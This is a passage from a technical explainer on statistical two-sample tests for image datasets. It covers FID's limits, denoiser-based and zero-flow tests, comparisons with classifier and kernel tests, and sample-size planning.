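Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the features, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the FID simplifies to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ₁ and σ₂ are standard deviations. For N(0, 1) and N(0.5, 1), the FID is 0.5², or 0.25. For N(0, 1) and N(0, 0.25), the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, so the FID is again 0.25.

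Ravuri, Rey and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding Deep Generative Models with Generalized Empirical Likelihoods* that two distributions can have the same means and covariances and still differ. In the earlier example of a normal distribution and a two-peaked one with the same mean and variance, the FID is exactly zero. Xiao and colleagues' check on SVHN uses FID, so it could also miss such differences.

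FID also tends to be positive when the distributions match, because it is computed from finite samples. For d independent features with variance 1 and n images per dataset, its average is then roughly 2d/n + d(d + 1)/(2n). With 100 features, this is about 5.2 for 1,000 images and 0.5 for 10,000. A real difference of 0.23 standard deviations in the mean of every feature would also give an FID of about 5.2. FIDs computed from different numbers of images are therefore not comparable.

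Even with equal numbers of images, the bias is larger for more varied datasets. This complicates an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, who trained diffusion models on artificial images made from either 10 or 100 freely varying inputs. The FID was consistently lower with 10, which they take as support for their theory. But they computed each FID from only 256 generated and 256 real images, and averaging over ten repetitions reduces the noise but not the bias. Part of the gap may therefore come from the greater variety of the images with 100 inputs. A permutation test would account for the bias when comparing two datasets, because the FIDs of the reshuffled datasets have the same bias if the distributions match.

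FID also depends on how the images are resized, since Inception v3 normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. Suppose we halve the width of an image whose pixel columns alternate between black and white. Keeping every second column gives an all-black or all-white image, while averaging neighbouring columns gives a grey one. The resizing method changes real photographs less, but fine textures and sharp edges can still produce different features. If two datasets were resized with different software, the FID between them may mostly measure the difference in resizing.

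The comparison also depends on which network supplies the features. Inception v3 learned to separate ImageNet's categories, so its features may omit details that matter for faces or medical scans. Ravuri and colleagues removed two of CIFAR-10's ten classes from a training set and checked how well different metrics identified the missing classes in the test set. Of two existing metrics, coverage had a lower error than improved recall with Inception features (0.158 versus 0.307), but a higher error with features from BYOL, a network trained without labels (0.220 versus 0.207).

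Their own method reweights the test images as little as possible so that their average features match those of the generated images. Test images whose weight falls to zero show what the generator is missing. In the same experiment, the method's error was 0.143 with Inception features and 0.147 with BYOL features.

Other replacements change the distance, the features or both. Kernel Inception Distance keeps the Inception features but replaces the fitted normal distributions with an MMD, which has an unbiased estimate. Ravuri and colleagues wrote in 2023 that MMD-based metrics had not been widely adopted, perhaps because the computation grows as the square of the number of images. FD-DINOv2 keeps FID's formula, so it still compares only means and covariances, but it takes its features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. CMMD combines an MMD with features from CLIP, a network trained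 to match images with captions. None of these has fully replaced FID, which Chakraborty and colleagues used in 2026. All of these metrics can also miss differences that their feature network discards.

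## How do denoising and flow models test for a difference?

Two tests from 2026 train generative networks on the datasets themselves, whereas FID uses a pretrained feature network. Neither test has to compute a density. The path-based test of English and colleagues compares how well two denoising networks restore a held-out image. The zero-flow test of Wang and colleagues draws straight lines from images in one dataset to images in the other and trains a network to predict their average direction. Both tests rely on a symmetry that holds when the two distributions match.

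### Scoring an image by how well it can be restored

The path-based test adds noise to every image x:

noisy image = a·x + σ·z

Here z is standard normal noise, drawn separately for each value in the image. English and colleagues set a = sin²(πs) and σ² = ½ − 2s², where s runs from 0 (pure noise) to ½ (the clean image). Pure noise has the same distribution whichever dataset the image came from, so a path can lead from dataset A to pure noise and then to dataset B. If the datasets share a distribution, the second half of the path is the first half in reverse, and an image that follows the average flow through the noise returns to where it started.

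Many clean images could have produced the same noisy image. The guess with the lowest average squared error is the average of these clean images, weighted by how probable each one is given the noisy image. A diffusion model learns the function that returns this guess, called the *denoiser* and written η. The denoiser depends on the training data. Given a very noisy frame from a car camera, a network trained on photographs with 30% night scenes will guess a brighter image than one trained on photographs with 45% night scenes.

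English and colleagues train one network on the training part of A and another on the training part of B. They then add noise to each held-out image, give the same noisy copy to both networks, and compute

score(x) = |x − η_B(noisy x)|² − |x − η_A(noisy x)|²

A positive score means A's denoiser restored the image better. The score is an average over several noise levels and noise draws. As with the two-model statistic T, the test statistic is the average score in A minus the average score in B, and a permutation test gives the p-value.

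### Why one noise level is enough in theory

English and colleagues prove that if the two ideal denoisers agree at a single noise level, short of pure noise, then the clean distributions are identical. They assume only that the data have finite variances. Their proof uses a known formula, Tweedie's identity, which links the denoiser to the density of the noisy images:

η(y) = [y + σ² × (slope of the log-density of noisy images at y)] / a

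So the denoiser shifts a noisy image towards places where noisy images are more common. The proof then takes three steps:

1. If the denoisers agree everywhere, the two log-densities of noisy images have the same slope everywhere, so they differ by at most a constant.
2. Both densities have a total probability of 1, so the constant is zero and the noisy images have the same distribution.
3. Adding Gaussian noise weakens the fine structure of a density but never erases it completely. Only one clean distribution can therefore produce a given noisy one.

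So if the datasets differ, their denoisers differ at every noise level, but the difference may be far too small to measure. Suppose a = 0.5 and σ² = 0.375, which is the halfway point between pure noise and clean data. Relative to the image, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 1.2. If two densities differ only by ripples that repeat every 0.5 units, the noise shrinks the ripples by a factor of about 10⁵¹. No test on real data could detect them at that noise level, so the test has to include lower noise levels.

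At the other extreme, a denoiser given pure noise can only return the average image of its dataset. With very heavy noise, the test therefore compares little more than the two average images.

### A one-dimensional example

Let A and B again be normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 0.5. Write r = a²/σ² for the signal-to-noise ratio. Both ideal denoisers are straight lines with the same slope, and B's lies above A's by

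0.5 / (1 + r)

On average, the restoration score is higher in A than in B by twice the square of this gap. The table also gives the Jeffreys divergence between the noisy versions of A and B. As the noise disappears, this divergence approaches 0.25 nats, its value for the clean data.

| Signal-to-noise ratio r | Gap between denoisers | Average score in A minus B | Jeffreys divergence of noisy data |
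|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure noise) | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.200 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.225 |

The denoisers' outputs differ most when the noise is heavy, because they then depend on patterns learned from the dataset as a whole. With little noise, the input is already close to the clean data, so both denoisers can recover it almost directly.

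A test can have high power even when the difference in scores is small, because the scores also vary less when there is less noise. At r = 1, averaging over infinitely many noise draws gives the point x a score of 0.0625 − 0.25x. This is half the score from exact densities, 0.125 − 0.5x, so both tests have the same power, 94% with 100 held-out points per dataset. One noise draw per point lowers the power to about 71%, while ten draws give about 92%. The extra draws only reduce noise that the test itself added, and do not count as extra observations.

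### Adding up the noise levels

The scores at different noise levels need weights before we can add them up. One choice of weights gives a total with a familiar meaning. Let D(r) be the average score difference at signal-to-noise ratio r. English and colleagues prove an identity that, written in terms of r, says

Jeffreys divergence of the noisy data at ratio R = ½ ∫₀ᴿ D(r) dr

The divergence starts at zero because both datasets look the same in pure noise. As the noise decreases, the divergence grows at half the denoisers' disagreement, so integrating half the disagreement gives the whole divergence. In the example, the disagreement D(r) is 0.5/(1 + r)², and half its integral from 0 to R is 0.25R/(1 + R), which matches the last column of the table.

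With these weights, the test estimates the same quantity as the two-model statistic T, but for slightly noisy data and without computing a density. Unlike T, the test depends on the choice of coordinates, because the noise and the squared error do. For example, if we replace brightness by its logarithm, the same noise hides detail in different parts of the image. This dependence fades only as the noise approaches zero.

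English and colleagues train the networks for s between 0.01 and 0.49, so the signal-to-noise ratio is at most about 50. In the one-dimensional example, this range still captures 98% of the Jeffreys divergence. For images scaled from −1 to 1, the lowest noise level has a standard deviation of about 18 grey levels, so very faint differences in texture count much less than they would in clean images.

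They also test a simpler scheme that gives every value of s the same weight. The Jeffreys weights place about 98% of their total on ratios above 1, which make up only 44% of the range of s and are where learned denoisers are least reliable. Each network also has to denoise images from the other dataset, which may look unlike its training images when there is little noise. This problem is milder under heavy noise because the two datasets then overlap.

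English and colleagues also run both schemes with networks that predict the direction of the path instead of the clean image. In theory, this only rescales the scores by a known factor at each noise level, but the networks make different errors, so the four versions of the test can give different answers. An analyst therefore has to choose one in advance or correct for trying several.

### Why bad denoisers can still give a good test

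Even a perfect denoiser makes errors, because noise destroys information. Its average squared error is the lowest possible for that dataset, and any other denoiser's error exceeds it by the average squared distance between the two denoisers' outputs. Write e_A(B) for this excess error when B's network restores images from A, and likewise for the other combinations. The unavoidable errors cancel in the score, and the expected value of the statistic is

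[e_A(B) − e_A(A)] + [e_B(A) − e_B(B)]

Each bracket is positive if the network trained on a dataset restores it better than the other network does.

The condition is stricter than necessary, since only the sum has to differ from zero. In the one-dimensional example at r = 1, suppose both networks always guess 1 too high. The brackets are then 0.5625 and −0.4375. The second is negative because A's network restores B better than B's own network does. But the sum is still 0.125, as with perfect denoisers. The power is also unchanged, because the shared error moves every score by the same amount.

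If both networks learn the same wrong denoiser, however, every score is zero and the test has no power. This could happen if the networks are too simple to represent the difference between the datasets, or if both training runs stop before the networks learn it. Sample quality is a poor guide to whether this has happened. When English and colleagues trained networks on only 50 images per dataset, the generated images were visibly noisy, but the test only requires that the two networks err differently.

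### Travelling from one dataset to the other

The zero-flow test builds on *flow matching*, a way to train image generators that is closely related to diffusion. It draws a point X from A and, independently, a point Y from B, and moves from X to Y in a straight line:

Z_t = (1 − t)X + tY, for t from 0 to 1

Many lines can pass through the same point z at the same time t. The *velocity* v_t(z) is the average of Y − X over those lines. A network can learn it by predicting Y − X from Z_t and t. Following the velocity from t = 0 to t = 1 turns the distribution of A into that of B. For image generation, A would be random noise.

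The velocity is not zero everywhere when A and B match, even though nothing needs to move. Shlenskii, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Midpoint Generative Models*. At t = 0, we know X exactly but know nothing about Y, so the average line points from X towards the mean of the data. Near t = 1, we know Y almost exactly but little about X. The point on the line gives equal information about both ends only at t = ½.

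If A and B match, the velocity at the midpoint is zero by symmetry. Drawing x from A and y from B is then just as likely as drawing y from A and x from B. The two pairs have the same midpoint but opposite directions, so their contributions to the velocity cancel.

In the car photographs, we can code a day scene as 0 and a night scene as 1, with 30% night scenes in A and 45% in B. The midpoint between a scene from A and a scene from B is 0.5 only if one is a day scene and the other is a night scene. The probability of drawing a day scene from A and a night scene from B is 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.315, and the probability of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165. The average direction at this midpoint is therefore (0.315 − 0.165)/(0.315 + 0.165), or about 0.31, towards night. It would be zero if A and B had equal shares of night scenes. For the two normal distributions with means 0 and 0.5, the midpoint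 velocity is 0.5 everywhere.

### When zero velocity implies equal distributions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced the midpoint criterion in *Zero-Flow Encoders* to learn compact representations of data, not to compare datasets. A test needs the converse, that zero velocity at every midpoint implies equal distributions, and this requires an extra condition. The paper on the zero-flow test requires that the characteristic functions, which describe how strongly each distribution varies at each frequency, are never zero. Shlenskii and colleagues instead require that the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially with their size.

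Without such a condition, the criterion can fail. Let f(x) be a density proportional to (sin(x/4)/x)⁴, and let A and B have the densities

f(x)(1 + cos 3x) and f(x)(1 − cos 3x)

A and B differ, since A has peaks where B has troughs, but their midpoint velocity is zero everywhere. Their characteristic functions are zero over whole ranges of frequencies, and extreme values are too common to meet the condition of Shlenskii and colleagues. Pixel values are bounded, so images always meet that condition and this problem does not arise when comparing them.

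### The flux version

Wang and colleagues remove the extra condition by using every time t instead of only the midpoint. At each place and time, they multiply the velocity by the density of points to get the *flux*, the flow of probability. If A and B match, swapping the two ends of each line reverses the direction of travel, so the flux at time t is the negative of the flux at time 1 − t. They prove that, if A and B have finite means, these two fluxes cancel at every t only when A and B match.

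This is because the probability in a region can change only by flowing in or out. The distributions of points at times t and 1 − t are the same at t = ½, where the two times coincide. If the fluxes always cancel, the distributions stay equal as t moves to 0, where they are A and B.

To measure the imbalance, one tosses a coin for each pair to choose whether the network's input is Z_t or Z_{1−t}, and withholds the result from the network. Let g be the average of Y − X given the network's input. Because the result is withheld, the input carries as much information about X as about Y at any time, so g is zero everywhere if A and B match. The *zero-flow discrepancy* is the average squared length of g over points and over times from 0 to ½.

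Shlenskii and colleagues introduced the same hidden coin toss to train image generators. On a toy spiral, their generator failed without the coin toss. With the midpoint alone, it reproduced the rough shape, but its samples were noisy, perhaps because a midpoint blends two examples, obscuring both. This suggests the other times help even when the midpoint is enough in theory.

Wang and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is at least the square of the Wasserstein distance between A and B. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn A into B. In the example with night scenes, 15% of the probability must move a distance of 1, so the squared Wasserstein distance is 0.15² = 0.0225. The discrepancy is 0.48 × 0.3125², or about 0.047. The proof adds up the imbalance in flux over time to get one way of turning A into B, which must move probability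 at least as far on average as the best way. The bound holds for the true g, so a network that learns g badly can still miss a large difference.

### Alignment instead of a squared estimate

The average squared length of a learned g is hard to use as a test statistic because a learned g is never exactly zero, even if the true one is. If each of 3,072 components had a random error of 0.02, the squared length would average about 1.2 on matching datasets. The distribution of this average depends on the network and how it was trained, so there is no general table of critical values. Swapping the two images in a held-out pair would not help either, because the hidden coin makes the network's input equally likely either way and the squared length has no sign to reverse. One could retrain the network for every shuffle of the data, but that would take a great deal of computation.

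Wang and colleagues avoid this by using the learned field h only as a direction. For each held-out pair, the score is the inner product

h(point on the line, t) · (Y − X)

This is positive if h points in roughly the direction the pair travels. If A and B match, the average is zero for any h that was not trained on the held-out pairs, however poor h is. If they differ, the average is positive whenever h agrees with g on average. The length of h does not matter, since doubling it doubles both the average and its spread.

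They train h in two ways. *ZF-Reg* uses ordinary flow matching to predict Y − X from the point and the time, so it learns g itself. *ZF-SNR* directly maximizes the ratio of the score's mean to its standard deviation, with a small penalty for stability. This ratio determines the test's power. With n held-out pairs and a one-sided 5% test, the power is roughly the probability that a standard normal variable is below √n × ratio − 1.645.

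ZF-Reg and ZF-SNR can differ even in a simple two-dimensional example. Suppose that the mean of B is 0.5 higher than that of A in both coordinates, and the standard deviation is 1 in the first coordinate and 10 in the second. The midpoint velocity is (0.5, 0.5) everywhere, so ZF-Reg would ideally learn that. Noise from the second coordinate then dominates the score, the ratio is only about 0.07, and 100 pairs give a power of about 17%. ZF-SNR would almost ignore the second coordinate, which would raise the ratio to about 0.36 and the power to about 97%. But maximizing the ratio on the training data can overfit it, so ZF-SNR won't necessarily have more power with real networks.

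Wang and colleagues form new pairs of images at every training step, so each image is paired with many others. They keep the held-out pairs fixed, because reusing an image in several pairs would make the scores depend on one another. To reduce noise, they average each score over both outcomes of the coin toss and over a few time points, usually two for images and three for other data.

Straight lines don't work for data such as words or categories, because nothing lies halfway between "cat" and "bus". If categories are converted to numbers, the discrepancy depends on the conversion. *Zero Flux* (2026) instead builds a mixed example by copying each coordinate from one of the two examples, chosen by a coin toss. For each mixed example, it takes a different value for some coordinate and compares how often that value belongs to the example from B with how often it belongs to the one from A. If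 the distributions match, the two are equally likely.

### What the tests still cost

Neither test needs invertible layers or a bound on the likelihood. Except in ZF-SNR, each network learns by ordinary regression. But both tests need separate data for training and testing. The main experiments for both use half of the images to train the networks and half to test.

English and colleagues reject one way around this, which is to generate new images from the trained models and check the symmetry on those. Their reason is that errors in the models would then look like differences between the datasets, and the test would no longer control the false-alarm rate.

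The training-free test in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, by English and colleagues, uses the same mirror symmetry and also avoids splitting the data. However, it smooths every kind of data the same way, so it cannot learn which features of an image matter.

Training can take fairly little compute. Wang and colleagues train a network with only 5,763 parameters for 2,000 steps on images of 64 by 64 pixels. English and colleagues train larger networks for 1,600 to 2,500 steps on small greyscale images. Larger photographs would need larger networks. Scoring takes two network evaluations for every noise draw or sampled time.

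Comparing many datasets takes fewer networks with denoisers than with zero-flow fields. Each denoiser learns from one dataset, so ten datasets need ten denoisers. An existing diffusion model trained on one of the datasets could serve as its denoiser after rescaling the input, provided the model was not trained on the held-out images. A zero-flow field learns from a pair of datasets, so comparing every pair among the ten takes 45 networks. However, each of these networks can use all its capacity to learn the difference between two datasets, whereas a denoiser has to learn everything about its own dataset, including what it shares with the others.

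## Do generative tests detect more than classifiers and kernel tests?

The denoising and zero-flow tests both require training networks on part of the data, which is worthwhile only if they detect differences that simpler tests miss. In their developers' experiments on small images, they usually detect more than simpler tests, sometimes far more. But the best version of each test varies by dataset, and kernel tests that need no training still do better in some comparisons.

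### Classifier tests

Lopez-Paz and Oquab proposed the *classifier two-sample test* in 2017. As Tian and colleagues describe it, the test involves training a classifier to tell A from B and checking whether its accuracy on held-out data beats chance. If the datasets are the same size and share a distribution, no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy. Repeatedly shuffling the held-out labels and recomputing the accuracy gives a p-value.

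Accuracy ignores how confident the classifier is. For the two normal distributions with means 0 and 0.5, the best possible classifier is right 59.9% of the time. With 100 held-out points per dataset, a one-sided test of its accuracy has about 85% power, while a one-sided test of the exact log-likelihood ratio has 97%.

A later version, by Cheng and Cloninger, compares the classifier's average *logit* in the two datasets. The logit is the log of the odds the classifier gives to A over B. With equally large datasets, the ideal logit at x is log [p(x)/q(x)], which is also the ideal score in the two-model test. A perfect classifier and a perfect pair of generative models would therefore give the same test, so any difference in power comes from how well each learns from limited data. A classifier only has to learn how A and B differ, but it learns from one label per image, whereas a denoiser has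 a target for every pixel.

Data scientists, especially in competitions, call the same idea *adversarial validation*. They train a classifier to separate training rows from test rows and measure its AUROC on held-out rows. If this is well above 0.5, they may drop the columns that distinguish the two sets, or validate their models on the training rows that look most like test rows. They often skip the p-value, which makes the AUROC hard to interpret. With 100 held-out rows per dataset, the AUROC varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so 0.55 is weak evidence of a difference, but with 2,000 the standard deviation falls to about 0.009 and the same score is strong evidence.

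### Kernel tests

Gretton and colleagues' 2012 test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A *kernel* k gives the similarity of two observations, and

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different observations from A, and y and y′ are different observations from B. A common kernel is exp(−|x − y|²/2h²), where h is the width. For the same two normal distributions and a width of 1, the average similarity is 0.577 within each dataset and 0.554 between them, so the squared MMD is 0.047.

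With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, but the power depends heavily on the width. Liu and colleagues (2020) therefore learn the kernel from the training part of the data:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y)

In this *deep kernel*, the network φ turns an image into features, κ compares the features, and q compares the images themselves. The small number ε keeps the kernel sensitive to differences that φ discards. Training maximizes the ratio of the squared MMD to its standard deviation, which largely determines the test's power.

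MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE use every observation in the test instead of splitting the data. They combine several fixed kernels, such as Gaussians of different widths, and set the threshold so that trying them all does not raise the false-alarm rate.

Adding kernels can also reduce power. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DUAL*, found that some random sets of five kernels had more power than all 20 together on a benchmark made of Gaussian clusters. When they paired one good kernel with each of several others, a slightly weaker partner helped more than a stronger one that mostly duplicated the first kernel, but a partner with very little power helped least.

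Theory also gives a reason not to expect generative tests to detect more than kernel tests in every case. Suppose we know only that two bounded densities in d dimensions differ by a function with s derivatives. In *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, English and colleagues show that the smallest difference any test can reliably detect shrinks with the sample size n as n^(−2s/(4s+d)), and that existing kernel tests already reach this rate. With two derivatives and ten dimensions, detecting a difference half as large takes about 23 times as much data. To do much better than kernel tests, a generative test has to use further structure in the data, such as the regularities of photographs.

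### Results for the path-based test

English and colleagues compared the four versions of their path-based test with six other methods. Every method had 2n observations from each dataset. Tests that need training used n of them for training and n for testing, while MMDAgg used all 2n for testing. The researchers trained each method five times and ran 50 tests after each training, at the 5% significance level.

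In the synthetic benchmark, each dataset is drawn from a mixture of two ten-dimensional normal distributions. The two mixtures differ only in how the first two coordinates are correlated within each component. In the image benchmarks, A contains images of one class, and in B exactly 10% of the images are replaced with ones from a similar class. The replacements are 8s among handwritten 3s, right lungs among CT scans of left lungs, and ankle boots among sneakers.

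The table shows the power of the main tests. AutoTST uses automated machine-learning software to fit a function and then compares the function's average value on the two datasets.

| Data | n | Path-based, worst to best version | AutoTST | MMDAgg | Deep kernel | Classifier logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 1,000 | 30.8% to 68.4% | 24.8% | 29.6% | 28.4% | 45.6% |
| MNIST digits | 200 | 50.0% to 66.8% | 41.6% | 30.8% | 15.2% | 12.0% |
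| Organ scans | 200 | 86.8% to 96.8% | 63.6% | 44.0% | 18.4% | 12.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 36.0% to 73.2% | 39.2% | 50.0% | 12.8% | 4.0% |

The 33-point gap on the organ scans, between 96.8% and 63.6%, is the largest in the study. On Fashion-MNIST, both versions that predict the direction of the path did worse than MMDAgg at every sample size. At n = 200, their power was 80.8% and 71.2%, compared with 96.4% for MMDAgg.

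Taking the best of four versions overstates the test's power, because an analyst has to choose one in advance. If the denoiser with equal weights is used every time, the test's power, averaged over sample sizes, is about 7 points higher than the best rival's on MNIST, 12 on the organ scans and 8 on Fashion-MNIST, but 1.5 points lower on the Gaussian mixtures. These are still good results for a test that English and colleagues did not tune.

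These figures are noisy because they come from only five training runs. Judging by the variation between runs, the gap between 68.4% and 45.6% on the Gaussian mixtures is only about two standard errors, while the gap on the organ scans is about five. On MNIST, the power of the equal-weight denoiser even fell from 60.4% to 53.2% as n rose from 180 to 200.

AutoTST, one of the rival tests, may also have been at a disadvantage because English and colleagues gave it each image as a plain list of pixel values, without information about which pixels were neighbours. A version built for images might have done better.

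The image benchmarks are also artificial. With n = 200, a test that counted right lungs would find 20 among B's held-out scans and none among A's, a split that fewer than one in a million random shuffles would produce. Anyone with labelled images could detect this shift by comparing label counts. The experiments are more relevant to unlabelled data, or to changes within a class that labels do not record.

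A test can have power even when its models generate visibly noisy pictures. With 50 Fashion-MNIST images per dataset for training and five boots among B's 50 held-out images, the equal-weight denoiser test had 27.2% power, about the same as MMDAgg's 26.0%. In another experiment, with 15 boots among the 50, it rejected every time.

### Results for the zero-flow test

Wang and colleagues compared colour photographs from CIFAR-10 with those from CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected to imitate CIFAR-10. They did not create the differences between these datasets by mixing classes. From each dataset, they used 1,000 images for training and 1,021 for testing, while the kernel tests that need no training used all 2,021.

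They also compared real CIFAR-10 images with the output of four image generators. ScoreSDE is a diffusion model, the rectified flow is a flow-matching model, MeanFlow generates an image in a single step, and StyleGAN-XL was trained to fool a classifier. These comparisons used 1,000 images per dataset, again split in half where a test needed training. The table shows power in percent, and the last row gives each generator's FID from 10,000 images.

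| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | ScoreSDE | Rectified flow | MeanFlow | StyleGAN-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZF-SNR | 99.5 | 32.3 | 40.3 | 59.6 | 36.3 |
| ZF-Reg | 99.8 | 10.0 | 16.6 | 35.0 | 23.2 |
| MMD-FUSE | 94.0 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 79.0 | 18.0 |
| MMDAgg | 86.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 75.0 | 22.0 |
| Deep kernel | 83.3 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 28.1 | 14.7 |
| AutoTST | 78.4 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 26.8 |
| Classifier logits | 43.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
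| Classifier accuracy | 40.1 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 12.6 |
| FID | n/a | 6.48 | 7.38 | 7.48 | 6.29 |

On CIFAR-10.1, both zero-flow tests rejected almost every time, while the classifiers missed the difference more than half the time. On generated images, ZF-SNR, which is trained directly for test power, did best for three of the four generators. For the fourth, MeanFlow, the two kernel tests that use all the data outperformed both zero-flow tests. ZF-Reg, which uses ordinary flow matching, was much weaker on generated images than on CIFAR-10.1.

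FID is a poor guide to how easily a test can tell generated images from real ones. The rectified flow and MeanFlow have almost equal FIDs, at 7.38 and 7.48, but MMD-FUSE detected the rectified flow's images 27% of the time and MeanFlow's 79% of the time. StyleGAN-XL had the lowest FID, but every test detected its images more often than ScoreSDE's. Some of the differences between StyleGAN-XL and ScoreSDE are within the noise.

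Wang and colleagues checked whether their test's advantage came from the design of its network. They compared ImageNet with ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected to imitate it, using 1,000 images per dataset for training and 1,000 for testing. ZF-SNR had a power of 63.5%. The deep kernel test had a power of 11.4% with its own network and 7.0% with one adapted from the zero-flow test. For the test based on a classifier's logits, the corresponding figures were 6.2% and 12.5%. The original networks of these two tests have more than 700,000 parameters, over 100 times as many as the zero-flow network, so neither size nor layout seems to explain the gap. It more likely comes from what the network learns to predict.

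The comparison was not quite even, though. Wang and colleagues chose their test's settings using an additional validation set as large as the training set, while the other tests were run with their published or default settings. They ran ten training runs with 100 tests each, but the version of CIFAR-10.1 that they used has only 2,021 images. All 100 tests after a given training run therefore had to use the same 1,021 images from it, so they are not fully independent. The images were also small, so the results provide little evidence about large, detailed ones.

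### Evidence from other researchers

All these figures come from the tests' own developers, and Taiji Suzuki co-wrote both papers. Neither paper includes the other's test. English and colleagues also left out MMD-FUSE, which beat MMDAgg in four of the five comparisons above from Wang and colleagues.

Results from Tian and colleagues allow a partial check of the figures for the rival tests. They ran the accuracy version of the classifier test on what appears to be the same ten-dimensional Gaussian mixture that English and colleagues used. With 4,000 observations in total, both groups found a power of about 29%. With 8,000, Tian and colleagues found 78%, while English and colleagues found 40%. The best path-based version had 96% power at that size, so its lead over the classifier test is 56 points using English and colleagues' figure and 18 points using Tian and colleagues' figure.

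Tian and colleagues also show that first training an autoencoder on all the images, without dataset labels, can raise the power of classifier and deep kernel tests. With 200 real MNIST digits and 200 generated ones, this raised the power of the test using the classifier's logits from 25% to 49%, compared with 32% for MMD-FUSE. With 800 real ImageNet photographs and 800 images from StyleGAN-XL, it raised the deep kernel test's power from 78% to 89%, compared with 79% for MMD-FUSE. Classifier and kernel tests may therefore gain some of the advantage of generative tests.

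But an autoencoder does not always help. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) studies a related kernel test on two image tasks with 1,500 observations. With features from an autoencoder, the test's power was 5.2% and 20.0% on the two tasks, no better than with features from an untrained network. Features trained for power gave 37.1% and 38.0%. Features that reconstruct an image well may omit the small details that distinguish two datasets. Tian and colleagues may have avoided this problem because they train further on the labelled data.

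Kernel tests are improving too. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) rescales the MMD according to how concentrated the two distributions are, and reports higher average power than the ordinary MMD for each of four kernels. In *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding*, Santoro and Panaretos (2025) fit a normal distribution to each dataset in the space defined by the kernel and use the KL divergence between the two as the statistic, which compares covariances as well as means. They report large gains over existing tests when the data have many dimensions or the difference is faint, but they did not compare their test with a generative one. Its computation time grows as the cube of the number of observations, so doubling the data takes eight times as long, and the computation has to be repeated for every shuffle.

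Another option that takes little compute is to compare average features from a pretrained network. In *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) do this for retinal photographs, using a network trained on a different collection. The test doesn't require setting data aside for training. They measure each image's influence by removing it and recomputing the statistic. As with FID, the test can only detect differences that the features preserve.

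For a dataset with a few thousand images, it seems sensible to run an aggregated kernel test and one generative test chosen in advance, and to conclude that the distributions differ if either p-value is at most 0.025. The kernel test requires no training, and the results on MeanFlow and Fashion-MNIST show that it can detect differences that a generative test often misses. The kernel test becomes slow on much larger datasets because its computation grows with the square of the number of images, while the computation for scoring images with a trained network grows only in proportion to their number.

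### Planning the sample size

Wang and colleagues' approximation for power can also tell us how much data to collect. It uses the signal-to-noise ratio of the held-out scores, which is their mean divided by their standard deviation. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with a power of 80%, the number of held-out pairs has to be about

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) / ratio]²

A standard normal variable is below 1.645 with probability 95% and below 0.842 with probability 80%. A ratio of 0.1 requires about 620 pairs, and a ratio of 0.05 requires about 2,470. Halving the ratio quadruples the number of pairs required.

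| Signal-to-noise ratio | Pairs for 50% power | Pairs for 80% power | Pairs for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68 | 155 | 271 |
| 0.1 | 271 | 618 | 1,082 |
| 0.05 | 1,082 | 2,473 | 4,329 |
| 0.02 | 6,764 | 15,456 | 27,055 |

These numbers exclude the training data. If half of the images go to training, a ratio of 0.05 requires nearly 5,000 images from each dataset.

We can estimate realistic ratios by solving the formula for the ratio that gives each reported power. On CIFAR-10.1, ZF-SNR's power of 99.5% with 1,021 pairs implies a ratio of about 0.13, so roughly 350 pairs would have given 80% power. Against ScoreSDE, its power of 32.3% with 500 pairs implies a ratio of about 0.053, so 80% power would take about 2,200 pairs. These figures are rough because the reported power is an average over training runs of different quality, and a larger training set would probably raise the ratio.

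The same formula works for tests that compare average scores in two unpaired datasets, such as the two-model and path-based tests. The ratio is then the difference between the two averages divided by √2 times the standard deviation of the scores, and n is the number of held-out images per dataset. A two-sided test replaces 1.645 with 1.96. For the normal distributions with means 0 and 0.5, exact densities give a ratio of 0.354, so a two-sided test needs 63 points per dataset for 80% power.

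For new data, the ratio has to come from a pilot study that uses images the network did not train on. The pilot has to be fairly large. With 400 pairs, the estimated ratio has a standard error of about 0.05, so an estimate of 0.1 is compatible with anything from almost zero to 0.2. The main study needs only 155 pairs if the ratio is 0.2, but no realistic number of pairs would be enough if it is near zero.

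Starting from the smallest difference that would matter is often easier. Suppose a pilot with 10% unfamiliar images in B gives a ratio of 0.1, but the car company wants to detect 5%. With the same network, the mean score falls by half and the scores' standard deviation hardly changes, so the ratio is about 0.05 and the company needs about 2,470 held-out pairs instead of 620. To detect 1%, it would need about 62,000.

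## Do the test sets of standard image benchmarks match their training sets?

The official test set of SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, does not match its training set, but CIFAR-10's appears to. Researchers have also collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The new sets differ measurably from the originals, and classifiers make many more errors on them.

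### The SVHN mismatch

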